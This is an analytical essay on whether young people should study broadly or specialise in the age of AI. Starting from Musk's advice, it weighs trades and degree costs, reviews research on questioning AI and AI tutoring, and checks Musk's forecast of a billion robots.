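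This difficulty would disappear if Musk is right about universal high income, because everyone would have what Devereaux's rich people had and nobody would need to persuade taxpayers that studying Homer helps the economy. Abundance would therefore remove the need to study for a living and strengthen the case for studying things for their own sake. Musk's earlier remark that it was fine to study something out of interest follows more naturally from his predictions than the reason he gave on Chinese television.

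### The charge that the rich keep the humanities for themselves

The art historian Roland Betancourt noticed the same connection between wealth and the humanities and was angrier about it. In *Humanities Hoarding*, an essay of 13 October, Betancourt (2026) complains that people keep calling the arts and humanities a luxury. He argues that if they are one, it is because the wealthiest people have systematically hoarded their lessons. He says the best-known technology leaders spend little time talking about science and engineering and a great deal talking about history and philosophy. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg like to discuss the Roman Empire, and the investor Peter Thiel studied philosophy at Stanford and muses about the Antichrist. Betancourt thinks Musk attacked Christopher Nolan's film of *The Odyssey* mainly to show that he knew Homer better than Nolan did. Meanwhile, Betancourt says, people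 mock ordinary students of English.

He also writes that when automation alarmed Americans in the 1950s, industrialists and unions called for more literature, philosophy and art rather than more technicians. But the National Association of Manufacturers, which he quotes from 1954, wanted both broad and technical study, much as Musk does now. It warned against turning Americans into "highly specialized cavemen", but it also wanted schools to put more emphasis on mathematics, electricity and mechanics.

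Musk's September advice contradicts Betancourt's charge of hoarding. Someone who wanted to keep the arts for himself would not recommend them to the audience of China's state broadcaster. The advice was not a sudden change of mind, either. Betancourt's own essay also contains a counterexample. He quotes Amodei's praise of the humanities and then says that "this is not the narrative they want you to hear", although Amodei runs a leading AI company and was speaking on television. His charge fits 2026 less well than it fits the years when the industry told everyone to study science and engineering.

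In other ways Musk's record does fit Betancourt's complaint that technology leaders enjoy this learning while helping to devalue it for everyone else. Musk has an Ivy League degree and has said that college is basically for fun. A rich family can treat that remark as a joke, but a family deciding whether to borrow for a history degree may take it as advice.

A billionaire who reads Homer doesn't stop anyone else from reading him, so "hoarding" is also not quite the right word. But the rich can keep the free time, the best teachers and the places at famous universities for themselves. In *This is not another Substack Post on AGI and The Humanities*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues that the humanities at top universities were never meant to supply skills for a first job, and that their role there is to give students access to opportunities.

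The future Musk predicts would deal with only part of this. If robots tutor every child and are too plentiful to hoard, as he predicts in the Chinese transcript, a poor child could have as good a history teacher as a rich one, and would have less need of a famous university for the lessons. But such universities would still have about the same number of places, and getting one would still be about as much of an advantage, at least while people compete for jobs.

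## The case for specialised training or skipping college

Several well-known people have given young people nearly the opposite of Musk's advice. Some tell them to master one field, some to learn a trade, and some not to pay for college. Most spoke before September 2026, and none seems to have been responding to Musk.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis software company Palantir, was the bluntest. In November 2025, he said that clever people, the kind who go to Yale, are "effed" if they have only "generalized knowledge" (Munis, 2026, *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs*). The quoted remark doesn't include his reason, but there is a good one.

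### Knowing enough to catch a mistake

General knowledge is the easiest kind to get from AI. A chatbot can usually explain inflation or the causes of the First World War well enough for a beginner, often for free. Graduates who know a little about many subjects therefore offer employers something AI already gives them. Employers have more trouble finding people who can tell when an expert-sounding answer is wrong. The tone is no guide, because chatbots write just as fluently when they are wrong.

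Suppose a man in England asks a chatbot to help him write his will, and it suggests his daughter's husband as a witness. Someone with good general knowledge would know that a will needs witnesses and see nothing wrong with the suggestion, but a solicitor would see that the daughter could lose her inheritance, because English law cancels gifts to a witness's husband or wife.

Cognitive science offers some support for this argument. In a 2007 essay reprinted in Reading Rockets' *Critical Thinking*, Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, argued that critical thinking depends on detailed knowledge of a particular field and transfers poorly from one field to another. For example, a student who has learned to discuss the American Revolution from both sides may never think to ask how Germans saw the Second World War.

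His explanation is that people notice a problem's surface, such as the story it tells, and miss the reasoning needed to solve it. In one experiment he describes, people read four problems with worked solutions, including one about buying vegetables for a garden. They then tried to work out the size of a marching band with between 45 and 200 members, where rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one musician over and rows of five come out even. The smallest number divisible by 12, 8 and 3 is 24, so the band must have one more member than a multiple of 24. The only such number in the range that is also divisible by five is 145.

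The garden problem needed the same method, but only 19 percent of people saw that they could use it. Even when the experimenters told people that the two problems were similar, only 35 percent solved the second one. "Always check what the AI tells you" is like that hint, because it tells people what to do without giving them the knowledge to do it.

Willingham also describes undergraduates who spent three weekly sessions experimenting with simulated electrical circuits. Those who knew more at the start planned more informative experiments and made better use of the results. He points out that a result can only look odd to someone who expected a different one. Likewise, a chatbot's wrong answer can only look odd to someone who expected a different answer.

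### What speakers at a Chinese computing conference advised

Bao Yungang, a chip researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reached a similar conclusion from his own teaching. He spoke in October 2026 at CNCC, a large annual computing conference in China, on a panel about what to study and do in the age of AI. According to China Youth Daily's *把AI当陪练 深耕基础学科教育* (2026), his team had an AI "student" design a chip by following a long set of teaching notes. He concluded that AI has broad knowledge, but that the depth it shows depends on how well its user understands the subject. He therefore wants students to master the basic principles of their field more thoroughly than before, so they can review AI's output.

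Speakers on software agreed with him. One said that people who succeed in building software with AI often have good training in software. Li Ge, a professor at Peking University, said universities must never give up teaching the fundamentals.

图灵人工智能's *大学学什么，才不会被AI淘汰？* (2026), a commentary on the panel, describes an exercise that would test this kind of knowledge. After students design a chip, the teacher plants three faults in it at random, and the students have an hour to find and repair them. Someone who had let AI do all the design work would probably struggle. The commentary compares knowledge to an internal measuring stick that people still need to judge answers, even though they no longer need it to produce them.

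Not everyone at the conference stressed depth. Zhao Zhong, a labour economist at Renmin University, said that how well students use AI depends on their liberal-arts knowledge, which is close to Musk's view. He also said universities should prepare people to keep learning all their lives. Zhang Wensong, a senior member of the society behind the conference, thought that AI will far outperform people wherever results can be measured, leaving people with judgement, feeling and taste. Another speaker compared education to the music, chess, calligraphy and painting that Chinese scholars once enjoyed for their own sake.

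The commentary lists eight abilities that the panel wanted universities to develop, including defining problems, checking evidence, weighing values and understanding other people. The list is hard to disagree with but is little help in choosing a course. Bao's advice is more useful because it rules out skipping the fundamentals on the grounds that AI can already supply that knowledge.

### The limits of depth

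Another experiment in Willingham's essay supports the case for broad knowledge. Students were asked how a treasure hunter with a flashlight and a bag could explore a cave without getting lost. About 75 percent of American students thought of filling the bag with sand and leaving a trail, compared with 25 percent of Chinese students. The experimenters attributed this to most of the Americans having grown up with Hansel and Gretel. The Chinese students did better on a puzzle based on a Chinese folk tale. Knowing a children's story is far from specialised training, yet it helped people solve a practical problem. But they knew the story very well, so the experiment gives less support to skimming many subjects.

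Willingham has since put his case more mildly. The summary of *How to teach critical thinking* (Willingham, 2019), a paper for the education department of New South Wales, Australia, says there is plenty of evidence for teaching critical thinking explicitly but mixed evidence on whether it transfers to new problems. Even the 2007 essay described a successful study, in which researchers taught children aged roughly seven to ten to change only one thing at a time in an experiment. The children could still do so seven months later with different materials.

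Deep knowledge also helps people spot mistakes only in their own field. The solicitor who spots the mistake in the will may need AI's help with a tax return, a rash and a leaking roof, and will be a beginner at all three. Willingham noted that even scientists with doctorates reason badly about problems in unfamiliar settings. Nobody can be an expert in everything they ask AI about, so for most questions people have only a little general knowledge to rely on.

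A more worrying problem for young specialists is that checking AI's work takes less time than doing the work themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, gave an example in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post. Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes, but now a chatbot writes it and she checks it in five, so she does the work of five people. Her knowledge is still necessary, but the health service needs far fewer people who have it. Hinton expects medicine to be an exception, because patients would happily use five times as much of it at the same price. He said that in most other work "you'd have to be very skilled" to have a job AI couldn't do, as Burleigh (2025) also reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*. His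 view supports training in depth, but mainly for students who expect to become very skilled.

Specialists can also pick too narrow a specialty. Yicai reported on 1 November that Wu Hanming of Zhejiang University wants chip designers to become architects who plan whole systems instead of only drawing layouts. Drawing layouts takes expertise, but AI is taking over that part of the job. Someone who understands chips as a whole has a better chance of moving to another part.

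These arguments are compatible with studying broadly first and specialising later. Students who have tried several subjects are more likely to choose a field that suits them, and can then spend years getting good at it. Yicai's Chinese summary of Musk's advice refers to laying a firm foundation of general knowledge, which suggests that specialisation would follow. But the word "foundation" is the translator's, and Musk left the question of specialising open. Broad study also takes time away from specialised training such as chip design, which takes Bao's students several years to learn.

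### Learning a trade

Hinton's best-known career advice, from June 2025, is much simpler: "Train to be a plumber" (CP24, 2025). He told Bartlett the same month that AI would take a long time to match people at handling physical things. Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution* quotes him giving the same advice at a conference in 2023, where his reason was that plumbers have to be very adaptable as well as skilled with their hands.

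Machines may take longer to master plumbing than law, even if plumbing seems easier, because what is easy for people is a poor guide to what is easy for machines. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. AI learned to write from an enormous quantity of existing text, and nobody has a comparable record of what a plumber's hands feel when a rusty joint starts to give. It is difficult for a robot even to work out from camera images where everything is in a cramped cupboard. Homes differ, and earlier owners have often altered the pipes in unusual ways. Mistakes also do more damage, since one bad attempt at a water main floods the kitchen, while a chatbot can harmlessly produce ten bad drafts of a letter.

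Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, recommends the trades because skilled workers are in demand. *Jensen Huang’s message to electricians and plumbers* (Bove, 2026) quotes his speech to Carnegie Mellon University graduates in May: "Electricians, plumbers, iron workers, technicians, builders—this is your time." The largest American technology firms may invest about $700 billion this year, much of it in data centres, and builders are hard to find. Huang has a financial interest in this construction, since the data centres will be full of his company's chips. His audience had also just finished degrees at an elite university. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked Huang in 2025 what he would study if he were 20 again, he chose the physical sciences over software, which is not a reason to skip college.

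Karp went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said AI "will destroy humanities jobs", and gave himself as an example of someone who studies philosophy at an elite school and then has trouble marketing it. He expected more than enough jobs for people with vocational training. He mentioned a former police officer with a junior-college education who now manages the US Army's Maven, a Palantir system that analyses drone images. He also praised technicians who build batteries, because a company can quickly retrain them for other work.

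The last example is an odd argument for specialised training, because Karp values these technicians for their ability to learn a different job, which is also what people who recommend broad study promise. *Palantir's billionaire CEO says only two kinds of people will succeed* (Fore, 2026) reports that in March Karp said the people sure of a future are those with vocational training and those who are neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as autism and his own dyslexia. He admires the second group's tendency to be "more of an artist" and to see things from a different direction. Training can't make someone neurodivergent, but many people study art partly to learn to see things differently.

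Other employers disagree with Karp about the humanities. Munis notes that Bob Sternfels, head of the consulting firm McKinsey, wants to look again at liberal-arts graduates, whom the firm had "deprioritized", as a source of creativity. This is encouraging for philosophers, but it also shows how quickly employers change their minds. A student who chose a subject to please McKinsey could find that the firm's preferences had changed by graduation.

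The obvious weakness of Huang's advice is that construction jobs are temporary. According to Fortune, a large data centre can employ up to 1,500 people during construction and about 50 afterwards, with each permanent job supporting another 3.5 nearby. That makes about 225 lasting jobs, or 15 percent of the number of builders. Bove also reports that data centre construction slowed in 2025, for the first time since 2020, and that other commercial building has been flat. Still, electricians can move from data centres to other buildings, such as hospitals. People will need plumbing whatever happens to AI companies, so Hinton's advice is safer than Huang's.

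Musk's forecast is a bigger threat to both. When Hinton recommended plumbing, Bartlett added "until the humanoid robots show up". A robot that can build a castle can presumably do plumbing too. If such robots are common within ten years, as Musk expects, an 18-year-old who starts an apprenticeship in 2026 will be only 28, with most of their working life ahead. The change could also be sudden, because digital systems can copy what they learn to one another, as Hinton told Bartlett. Once one robot could fit a boiler, the rest could quickly learn to do it too.

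Hinton guessed that AI better than people at almost everything would arrive in 10 to 20 years, so he was recommending plumbing only until then. But plumbers could be well paid for a long time before that happens, particularly if robots arrive later than Musk expects. If Hinton is right, such AI would also ruin most careers that start with a degree, so his forecast is not much of a reason to choose college over plumbing.

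Learning a trade fits with most of what Musk recommended. Plumbers can read history, and they already know more practical engineering than most graduates. Karp warned about having philosophy and no other skill, which is a good reason for a philosopher to learn a trade such as welding, but the warning doesn't apply to a welder who wants to study philosophy.

### Paying for a degree

In June 2026 Peter Diamandis, the podcaster who had interviewed Musk in January, claimed that universities charge up to $300,000 for skills that a chatbot offers free. That figure is realistic for the most expensive universities. A year at Harvard costs over $87,000, according to a Fortune headline from March, or about $350,000 over four years. Many students pay far less because of grants, and public universities are usually cheaper. The full price also generally includes a room and meals, so not all of it pays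 for teaching.

Diamandis has a point about teaching. Universities could once charge a lot for it because few people understood a subject well enough to explain it, and a student who wanted private help had to pay for a tutor. Chen Wenguang, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the CNCC conference that AI can now fit lessons to each student cheaply. Wen Jirong, who chaired the panel, said that quite a few students now call university pointless because they spend years being taught knowledge that is ten years old, and some graduate students have left.

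The panel also discussed a popular online story about a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who prepared in 48 hours for an oral exam in an unfamiliar subject, using Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool for studying documents. He asked it for the five main ways experts in the field think, the three things they disagree about most, and then ten questions that would separate people who understood the subject from people who had memorised phrases. If the story is true, he learned quickly because he asked excellent questions, as Musk would have predicted. But he already had a strong education. According to the commentary on the panel, a weaker student might collect plausible nonsense, and probably no one could learn algorithms or chip design this way, because those take long practice.

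A chatbot is therefore a better substitute for some courses than for others. It can discuss history, economics or the principles of engineering with someone who has only a laptop and access to a library, but it can't provide the laboratory, welding equipment or chip factory that some specialised training requires. So Diamandis's argument applies more to the broad education Musk recommends than to much specialised training. A student who can afford only one of them might sensibly pay for the training and get the general knowledge free.

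Palantir also invites school leavers to "skip the debt" through its Meritocracy Fellowship, which pays $5,400 a month and lets fellows interview for a full-time job after four months. But Fore reports that Palantir took 22 people from more than 500 applicants in the first round and required test scores good enough for an Ivy League university. Most of those fellows would probably have done well anywhere. Palantir has stopped using degrees to select people but still uses test scores, which doesn't help someone whose scores were ordinary.

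Since Musk didn't say where to study, his advice is no reason to borrow $300,000. People can study widely at a cheap public college or by reading after work, and they can also spend a lot on a very narrow degree. For someone who could learn alone, a college mostly adds company, a certificate and pressure to do the work. Microsoft's Jaime Teevan told The Wall Street Journal that critical thinking develops through "friction", by which she meant doing hard things, and she thinks a traditional liberal-arts education is important for that. A chatbot can supply friction if a student asks for it. It could plant three faults in a chip design as well as any teacher, but the student would have to resist asking it where they are.

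## Does wide knowledge make people better at instructing AI?

Musk's argument holds only if three things are true: people who know more ask better questions, better questions get better results from AI, and wide knowledge helps more than deep knowledge of one field. Experiments suggest that people need some relevant knowledge to ask good questions. The evidence that better questions get better results from AI is weaker, and the evidence on breadth is weaker still, because the main records of how people use AI don't show what they studied.

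### How much people need to know to ask a question

A research seminar on computing was meant for beginners, but they asked few questions, while expert programmers asked so many that they took over the discussion. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, tested whether this was part of a general pattern. A journal published the study in 1979. Norman later wrote that Naomi Miyake, then his doctoral student, had the idea and did the work.

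The participants were 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors (programs for typing and changing text). Half the students first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands in one editor. Everyone then learned a different editor from a manual, reading a sentence or two at a time and saying aloud any questions that came to mind, which the experimenter never answered. Half of each group had an easy manual, which used plain language and began with concrete examples. The others had a technical manual that began with abstract concepts.

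With the easy manual, the untrained students asked an average of 20.9 questions and the trained students asked 6.5. With the hard manual, the trained students asked more, averaging 19.1 questions to the untrained students' 16.2. That gap is small given how much the students varied in talkativeness. To adjust for this, Miyake and Norman also counted each student's questions about an African board game, which they had deliberately explained obscurely. After the adjustment, the trained students clearly asked more about the hard manual. Miyake and Norman's explanation is that beginners lack a framework for forming questions about difficult material, while people who already understand the material have no gaps to ask about.

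This partly supports Musk. But the students who had the easy manual and no training asked the most questions, more than any group given half an hour of training. A chatbot can rewrite almost any explanation in plainer language, so a beginner might be able to ask good questions that way, without years of study first.

The training was also very narrow. The students learned three commands in a program much like the one they were about to use, and all of them were undergraduates at the same university, so their general education was probably similar. The experiment therefore shows the value of relevant knowledge but doesn't test general knowledge. Still, the result is encouraging for people who study widely, because if less than an hour of relevant training is enough to change what people ask, someone could learn that much in many subjects. Young people can't know which subjects they will need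 to ask about decades later, and knowing a little about many subjects makes them more likely to know something relevant.

More questions aren't necessarily better ones. *Question asking*, by Hans van der Meij, examined the kinds of questions children asked when working out the meanings of words. When fifth-grade pupils made up their own questions, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more general ones. This finding is closer to Musk's point than a count of questions is, since a person who can only ask a robot for "a nice castle" is asking a general question.

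### The rise and decline of prompt engineering

In the first years of chatbots, wording mattered a great deal, often for reasons unrelated to general knowledge. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised one model's score from about 18 percent to about 79 percent. Even a very well-read person might not have guessed that this sentence would help, because its effect depended on how the model worked. In 2023, companies were willing to pay people who knew such facts about models.

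By May 2025, Fortune was describing prompt engineering as a six-figure job that AI had made obsolete, in an article that Fore links to in his report on Musk's interview. Developers had trained newer models on many examples of ordinary instructions and good responses, so users no longer had to find special wording. Many models also began to work through hard problems step by step without being told to.

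These changes made the wording of a request matter less, but people still have to decide what to request. The biologist Yuan Junying gave an example at a forum of leading scientists in Shanghai, Yicai reported on 1 November 2026. As a doctoral student at Harvard, she asked how cells die. The question was easy to word, but her adviser tried to talk her out of pursuing it, and she could find hardly any other researchers working on it. The question opened up the study of programmed cell death, in which cells destroy themselves in an orderly way.

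Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told the same forum that AI lets young researchers test an idea in an afternoon instead of a year, so good scientific questions are now the scarce resource. Yuan went further and said that AI can't ask a good question. That is a bold claim when AI is improving so quickly, and her evidence was her own career rather than a test of any AI.

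Her example doesn't clearly favour broad study, either. She needed to know enough biology to see that the question was open, but her adviser, who presumably knew more, thought it was a poor choice. People who know a field very well can stop noticing its simplest questions, much as Miyake and Norman's trained students found little to ask about the easy manual.

The decline of prompt engineering as a job weakens only part of Musk's argument, because he was also talking about deciding what to request. The useful phrases people memorised in 2023 have lost most of their benefit, but someone who read about Roman heating that year might still think to ask for warm floors.

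### What records of AI use show

Early evidence suggested that AI helps some people much more than others. In 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On average, it made no difference to their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, while those who were struggling did worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AI has improved so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest. The trial also grouped owners by business performance, which is a poor guide to how widely they had studied.

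Anthropic published more recent evidence in its January report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026). It had its AI model, Claude, estimate from anonymised conversations how many years of schooling someone would need to understand a user's prompt and Claude's reply. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reported that across countries the two figures had a correlation of more than 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, and concluded that better prompts lead to better answers.

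The correlation shows that Claude matches the level of the question, but it doesn't show that educated people get more of what they want. If a physicist asks about magnets in technical language and a parent asks in plain language, Claude will probably answer each in the language they used. Both replies may be correct, and the plain one may be more useful to the parent.

In *Learning curves*, published in March, Anthropic (2026) used a week of conversations from February 2026 to compare the success rates of people who had signed up at least six months earlier with those of newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users might have been bringing Claude easier tasks, so Anthropic also compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap fell to about 3 points, but was about 4 points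 when Anthropic also allowed for the user's country, the purpose of the conversation and the version of Claude.

People may get better at using Claude with practice, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have left. The prompts of longer-standing users also took more schooling to understand, by almost a year for each year since they had signed up. Practice may have made users more ambitious, or well-educated people may have tended to join first, so the data can't separate education from experience. The results are also weaker because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

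If practice is the right explanation, it fits Musk's own advice less well than it fits the Chinese headlines about learning to ask questions. A few months of using a chatbot would be a much cheaper way to gain 4 percentage points than a broad degree.

People who had used Claude for longer were also less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction and more likely to go back and forth to improve the result. If this is why they did better, the useful skill is closer to editing than to phrasing a question. An editor has to recognise what is wrong with a draft, and knowledge helps with that too.

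Anthropic may soon have more evidence on this question. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) added a survey of users, launched in April, about how AI is changing their work and what they want from it. If Anthropic also asked them what they had studied, it could compare historians, engineers and people with mixed degrees doing the same task.

### An AI tutor that pupils rarely questioned

Musk expects robots to teach children one to one. In one large school trial, pupils had a similar AI tutor on a screen but hardly used it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended small remedial groups for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy, an education website,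 with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons.

Khanmigo offers hints and asks questions instead of giving answers. During the trial, pupils could open it from any exercise with one click. Message records for 563 pupils in the second year show that 96 percent tried it at least once. But the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

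Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. About 39 percent were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on ready-made requests such as "Help me check my answer." Another 13 percent were things like "idk" or demands for the answer.

Only about 9 percent of pupils' messages to Khanmigo were off the subject, including requests for jokes and an essay on the history of pizza. A news article by Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Gave 12-Year-Olds Access to an AI Tutor*, wrongly reported that when pupils did use Khanmigo, it had nothing to do with their schoolwork.

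The programme raised scores a little. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that being in a chosen grade raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and that taking part for the whole of the second year raised them by about 0.14. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.14 would move a pupil from the middle to just ahead of 56 percent of pupils. The estimate for the first year was close to zero.

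Khan Academy has suggested that the larger figure measures the benefit of using its website and Khanmigo together instead of other teaching software, because the comparison group also used such software. This is roughly right, although four of the 18 schools used no software in the comparison lessons. But the figure is weak evidence of what Khanmigo itself adds. The gains per hour were similar to those from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more, and after Oreopoulos and Low adjusted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better.

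Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason pupils asked so little. In April, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, acknowledged that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students. According to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he said that AI tutoring doesn't necessarily motivate students or fill the gaps in knowledge that stop them asking questions. Miyake and Norman would have predicted that beginners given material that is too hard would ask few questions.

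Lack of interest seems at least as important. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way. Students in another AI tutoring programme were supposed to spend two half-hour sessions a week on it but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report.

The pupils' messages suggest both reasons. One pupil asked Khanmigo what "perpendicular" means, which takes almost no knowledge beyond noticing an unfamiliar word. Another told it to give the answer because there was no point in doing the problem again. The second pupil knew what to ask for and asked clearly, but Khanmigo refused, as Khan Academy had designed it to. An ordinary chatbot would have given the answer, so the trial is a poor guide to whether these pupils could instruct one.

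People can get what they ask for from AI without learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided this harm.

The Tennessee trial was one direct but weak test of whether knowledge helps. If pupils who knew more mathematics at the start were better at using the program, they should have gained more from it. Oreopoulos and Low detected no difference in gains. But all the pupils were behind, which limited how much their knowledge could differ, and the estimates could rule out only a large effect.

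### Who supplied the knowledge in the chip experiment

Bao Yungang's chip experiment is a more promising example for people who favour deep knowledge. His "AI student" was OpenAI's programming system Codex, running the GPT-5.5 model. It worked on the same kind of project as the undergraduates in his teaching programme, who design a chip from scratch. According to China Youth Daily, it produced a design ready for trial manufacture in 150 hours, while undergraduates take several years. But according to 图灵人工智能, the commentary on the conference panel, the team spent 150 hours creating the AI student, so it is unclear whether the figure includes people's time.

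The AI followed teaching notes of 450,000 Chinese characters, roughly the length of three or four novels. Bao credits the people who wrote the notes with guiding the work. They also set the task, which came from their course.

Neither account says who checked the result, so "ready for trial manufacture" can mean that the design passed automatic tests, that an expert approved it, or both. Neither mentions a finished chip, and a design that passes its checks can still fail when manufactured. Yicai quotes Lü Guangquan, chairman of a chip-equipment maker, as saying that only 5 percent of chip projects in 2026 work the first time they are made, compared with 32 percent in 2012. A student's chip is presumably much simpler than most of these, so it should have a better chance.

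The experiment also doesn't test Bao's conclusion that an AI's depth depends on its user's. To do that, he would have to give the same AI to people with different amounts of knowledge, or give it notes of different lengths. According to the commentary, 4,500 characters of notes would obviously not have been enough, and 450 still less. The claim may well be true, but the commentary contains no report of anyone testing it. Another team at Bao's institute, however, says that AI automatically designed a processor last year that performs about as well as a mainstream one from more than ten years ago.

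Even if the notes were essential, that wouldn't mean every user has to be an expert. The experts wrote them once. If the AI can turn them into a chip, it can presumably do so again for someone who has never read them.

Something like this has already happened with a simpler task. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding*, Krupp, Venn and Wehn (2026) had 18 high-school students with no experience of chip design use a website where an AI assistant guided them from an idea to a finished design. In 90 minutes the students produced eight working designs for chips that generate a video signal, and every group's design was ready to send for manufacture. These were beginners' projects, and one of the researchers works for Tiny Tapeout, the company whose tools the website uses. Still, the students succeeded without deep knowledge of chips and, as far as anyone knows, without unusually broad knowledge of other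 subjects.

In both cases, people who understood chips had written the notes or built the website beforehand, and so had already decided what a good design needed. This works well for tasks that many people want done in much the same way, but less well for Musk's castle, because no expert can write down in advance what a particular owner will want.

### If the AI asks the questions

If a robot questioned the castle's owner before building, the first request would matter less. But people would have to reply, and the Tennessee pupils often didn't. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after a page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Pupils might respond differently to a question about a mistake they had just made than to an open chat window.

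Oreopoulos and Low also describe a trial in five British secondary schools that came closer to that. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the software opened a conversation about it. AI wrote the tutor's messages, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. These pupils did at least as well as those who had only a human tutor. They believed they were talking to a person, which may have made them more willing to reply.

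Khan Academy is moving in the same direction. Its *Learning in the Open* describes a new version of Khanmigo that has information on which skills a pupil has mastered and can offer to go over missing basics. If a tutor does this well, pupils no longer have to work out for themselves what they don't know, which was the hard part for Miyake and Norman's beginners.

Someone who wants a castle will be much keener to answer questions than a 12-year-old doing remedial mathematics, but the difficulty is understanding them. If a robot asks whether the walls should be ashlar or rubble, the owner has to know those terms already. A better robot would explain that ashlar is neatly cut stone, show a picture of each and mention the cost, so that a complete beginner could choose.

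Knowledge would still help the owner catch the AI's wrong assumptions and judge the result. An AI will ask only about the gaps it notices. If it wrongly assumes that the castle is for tourists, it may ask twenty sensible questions about car parks, and the owner has to notice the mistake. Longer-standing Claude users' advantage may come partly from this kind of correction.

So if an AI asks clarifying questions, people would probably need less knowledge at the start of a task and more at the end. Broad study prepares them reasonably well to spot mistakes about what the owner wants. To catch a technical mistake, such as a wall too thin for its height, the owner needs an engineer or a second AI to check the first AI's work.

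### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most direct test would randomly assign people to gain broad or deep knowledge. Researchers could recruit about 1,600 adults and divide them at random into four equal groups. The first group would take a 40-hour course covering ten subjects, with four hours on each. The second would spend all 40 hours on one of those subjects, chosen at random. The third would spend the time practising with AI, and the fourth would take no course. With 400 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups.

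Everyone would then use the same AI for the same tasks. Some tasks would need only one of the ten subjects, and others, such as planning a small museum in an old mill, would need several. For each task, the researchers would randomly decide whether the AI had to act on the first request or could ask questions before starting. Experts who didn't know which course each participant had taken would grade the results. For tasks where taste matters as much as correctness, participants would also look at a range of other people's results and say whether they still preferred their own.

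The researchers would need to measure asking and judging separately. To measure asking, they could give the AI each person's first request several more times and grade what it produced without further help. To measure judging, they could give everyone the same flawed plan and count the flaws each person found.

If Musk is right, the people who took the broad course should write the best first requests, especially for tasks that need several subjects. If Bao is right, people should do much better than the broad group in the subject they studied in depth. If the people who practised with AI do best everywhere, students would be better off using chatbots than studying widely to learn to instruct AI. If the groups do equally well when the AI can ask questions, Musk's reason for broad study will matter less as AI gets better at asking them.

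Forty hours is much less than a degree, so a longer study would have to follow. A university with too many applicants could use a lottery to offer those willing to take either programme a place on a broad one or a specialised one. Three years later, the researchers could give both groups the same tasks and know that any difference didn't come from the kind of person who chooses each programme. They would also have to repeat the tasks with each new generation of AI, because an advantage from wording requests well could disappear before the students graduate.

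## Will money and paid work stop mattering?

Musk recommended broad study while predicting a future where nobody needs to earn a living. If he is right about that future, salary is a poor reason to choose a subject. But his timetable looks too fast, because reaching a billion robots by 2036 would require faster growth than the yearly doubling he talks about. Some things would stay scarce however many robots there were, and people would still need money, or something else, to decide who gets them.

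### A billion robots by 2036

Musk forecast a billion humanoid robots in ten years, 10 billion in 15 and 100 billion in 20. His reasoning, in the Chinese transcript of the September interview, is that if the number roughly doubles every year, it will grow tenfold every three or four years.

His rule about doubling is right, since tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings. But his dates put five years between one tenfold rise and the next, which means growth of about 58 percent a year, much slower than the annual doubling he gave. If the number of robots doubled every year, a billion in 2036 would become 32 billion in 2041 and about a trillion in 2046, or more than 100 for every person alive.

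The first billion is the harder part. Nobody seems to publish a count of the humanoid robots in use, but shipments give a rough idea. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists conflicting counts for the same six months, with 19,100 for the whole world in one and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone in another.

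Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects humanoid robot shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, up 210 percent from 2025, as 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026) reported. That implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025. With a few thousand from earlier years, there may be about 70,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2026, assuming none has broken.

To get from 70,000 robots to a billion in ten years, the number would have to multiply by about 2.6 every year. With Musk's yearly doubling, there would be only about 72 million at the end of 2036 and a billion late in 2040.

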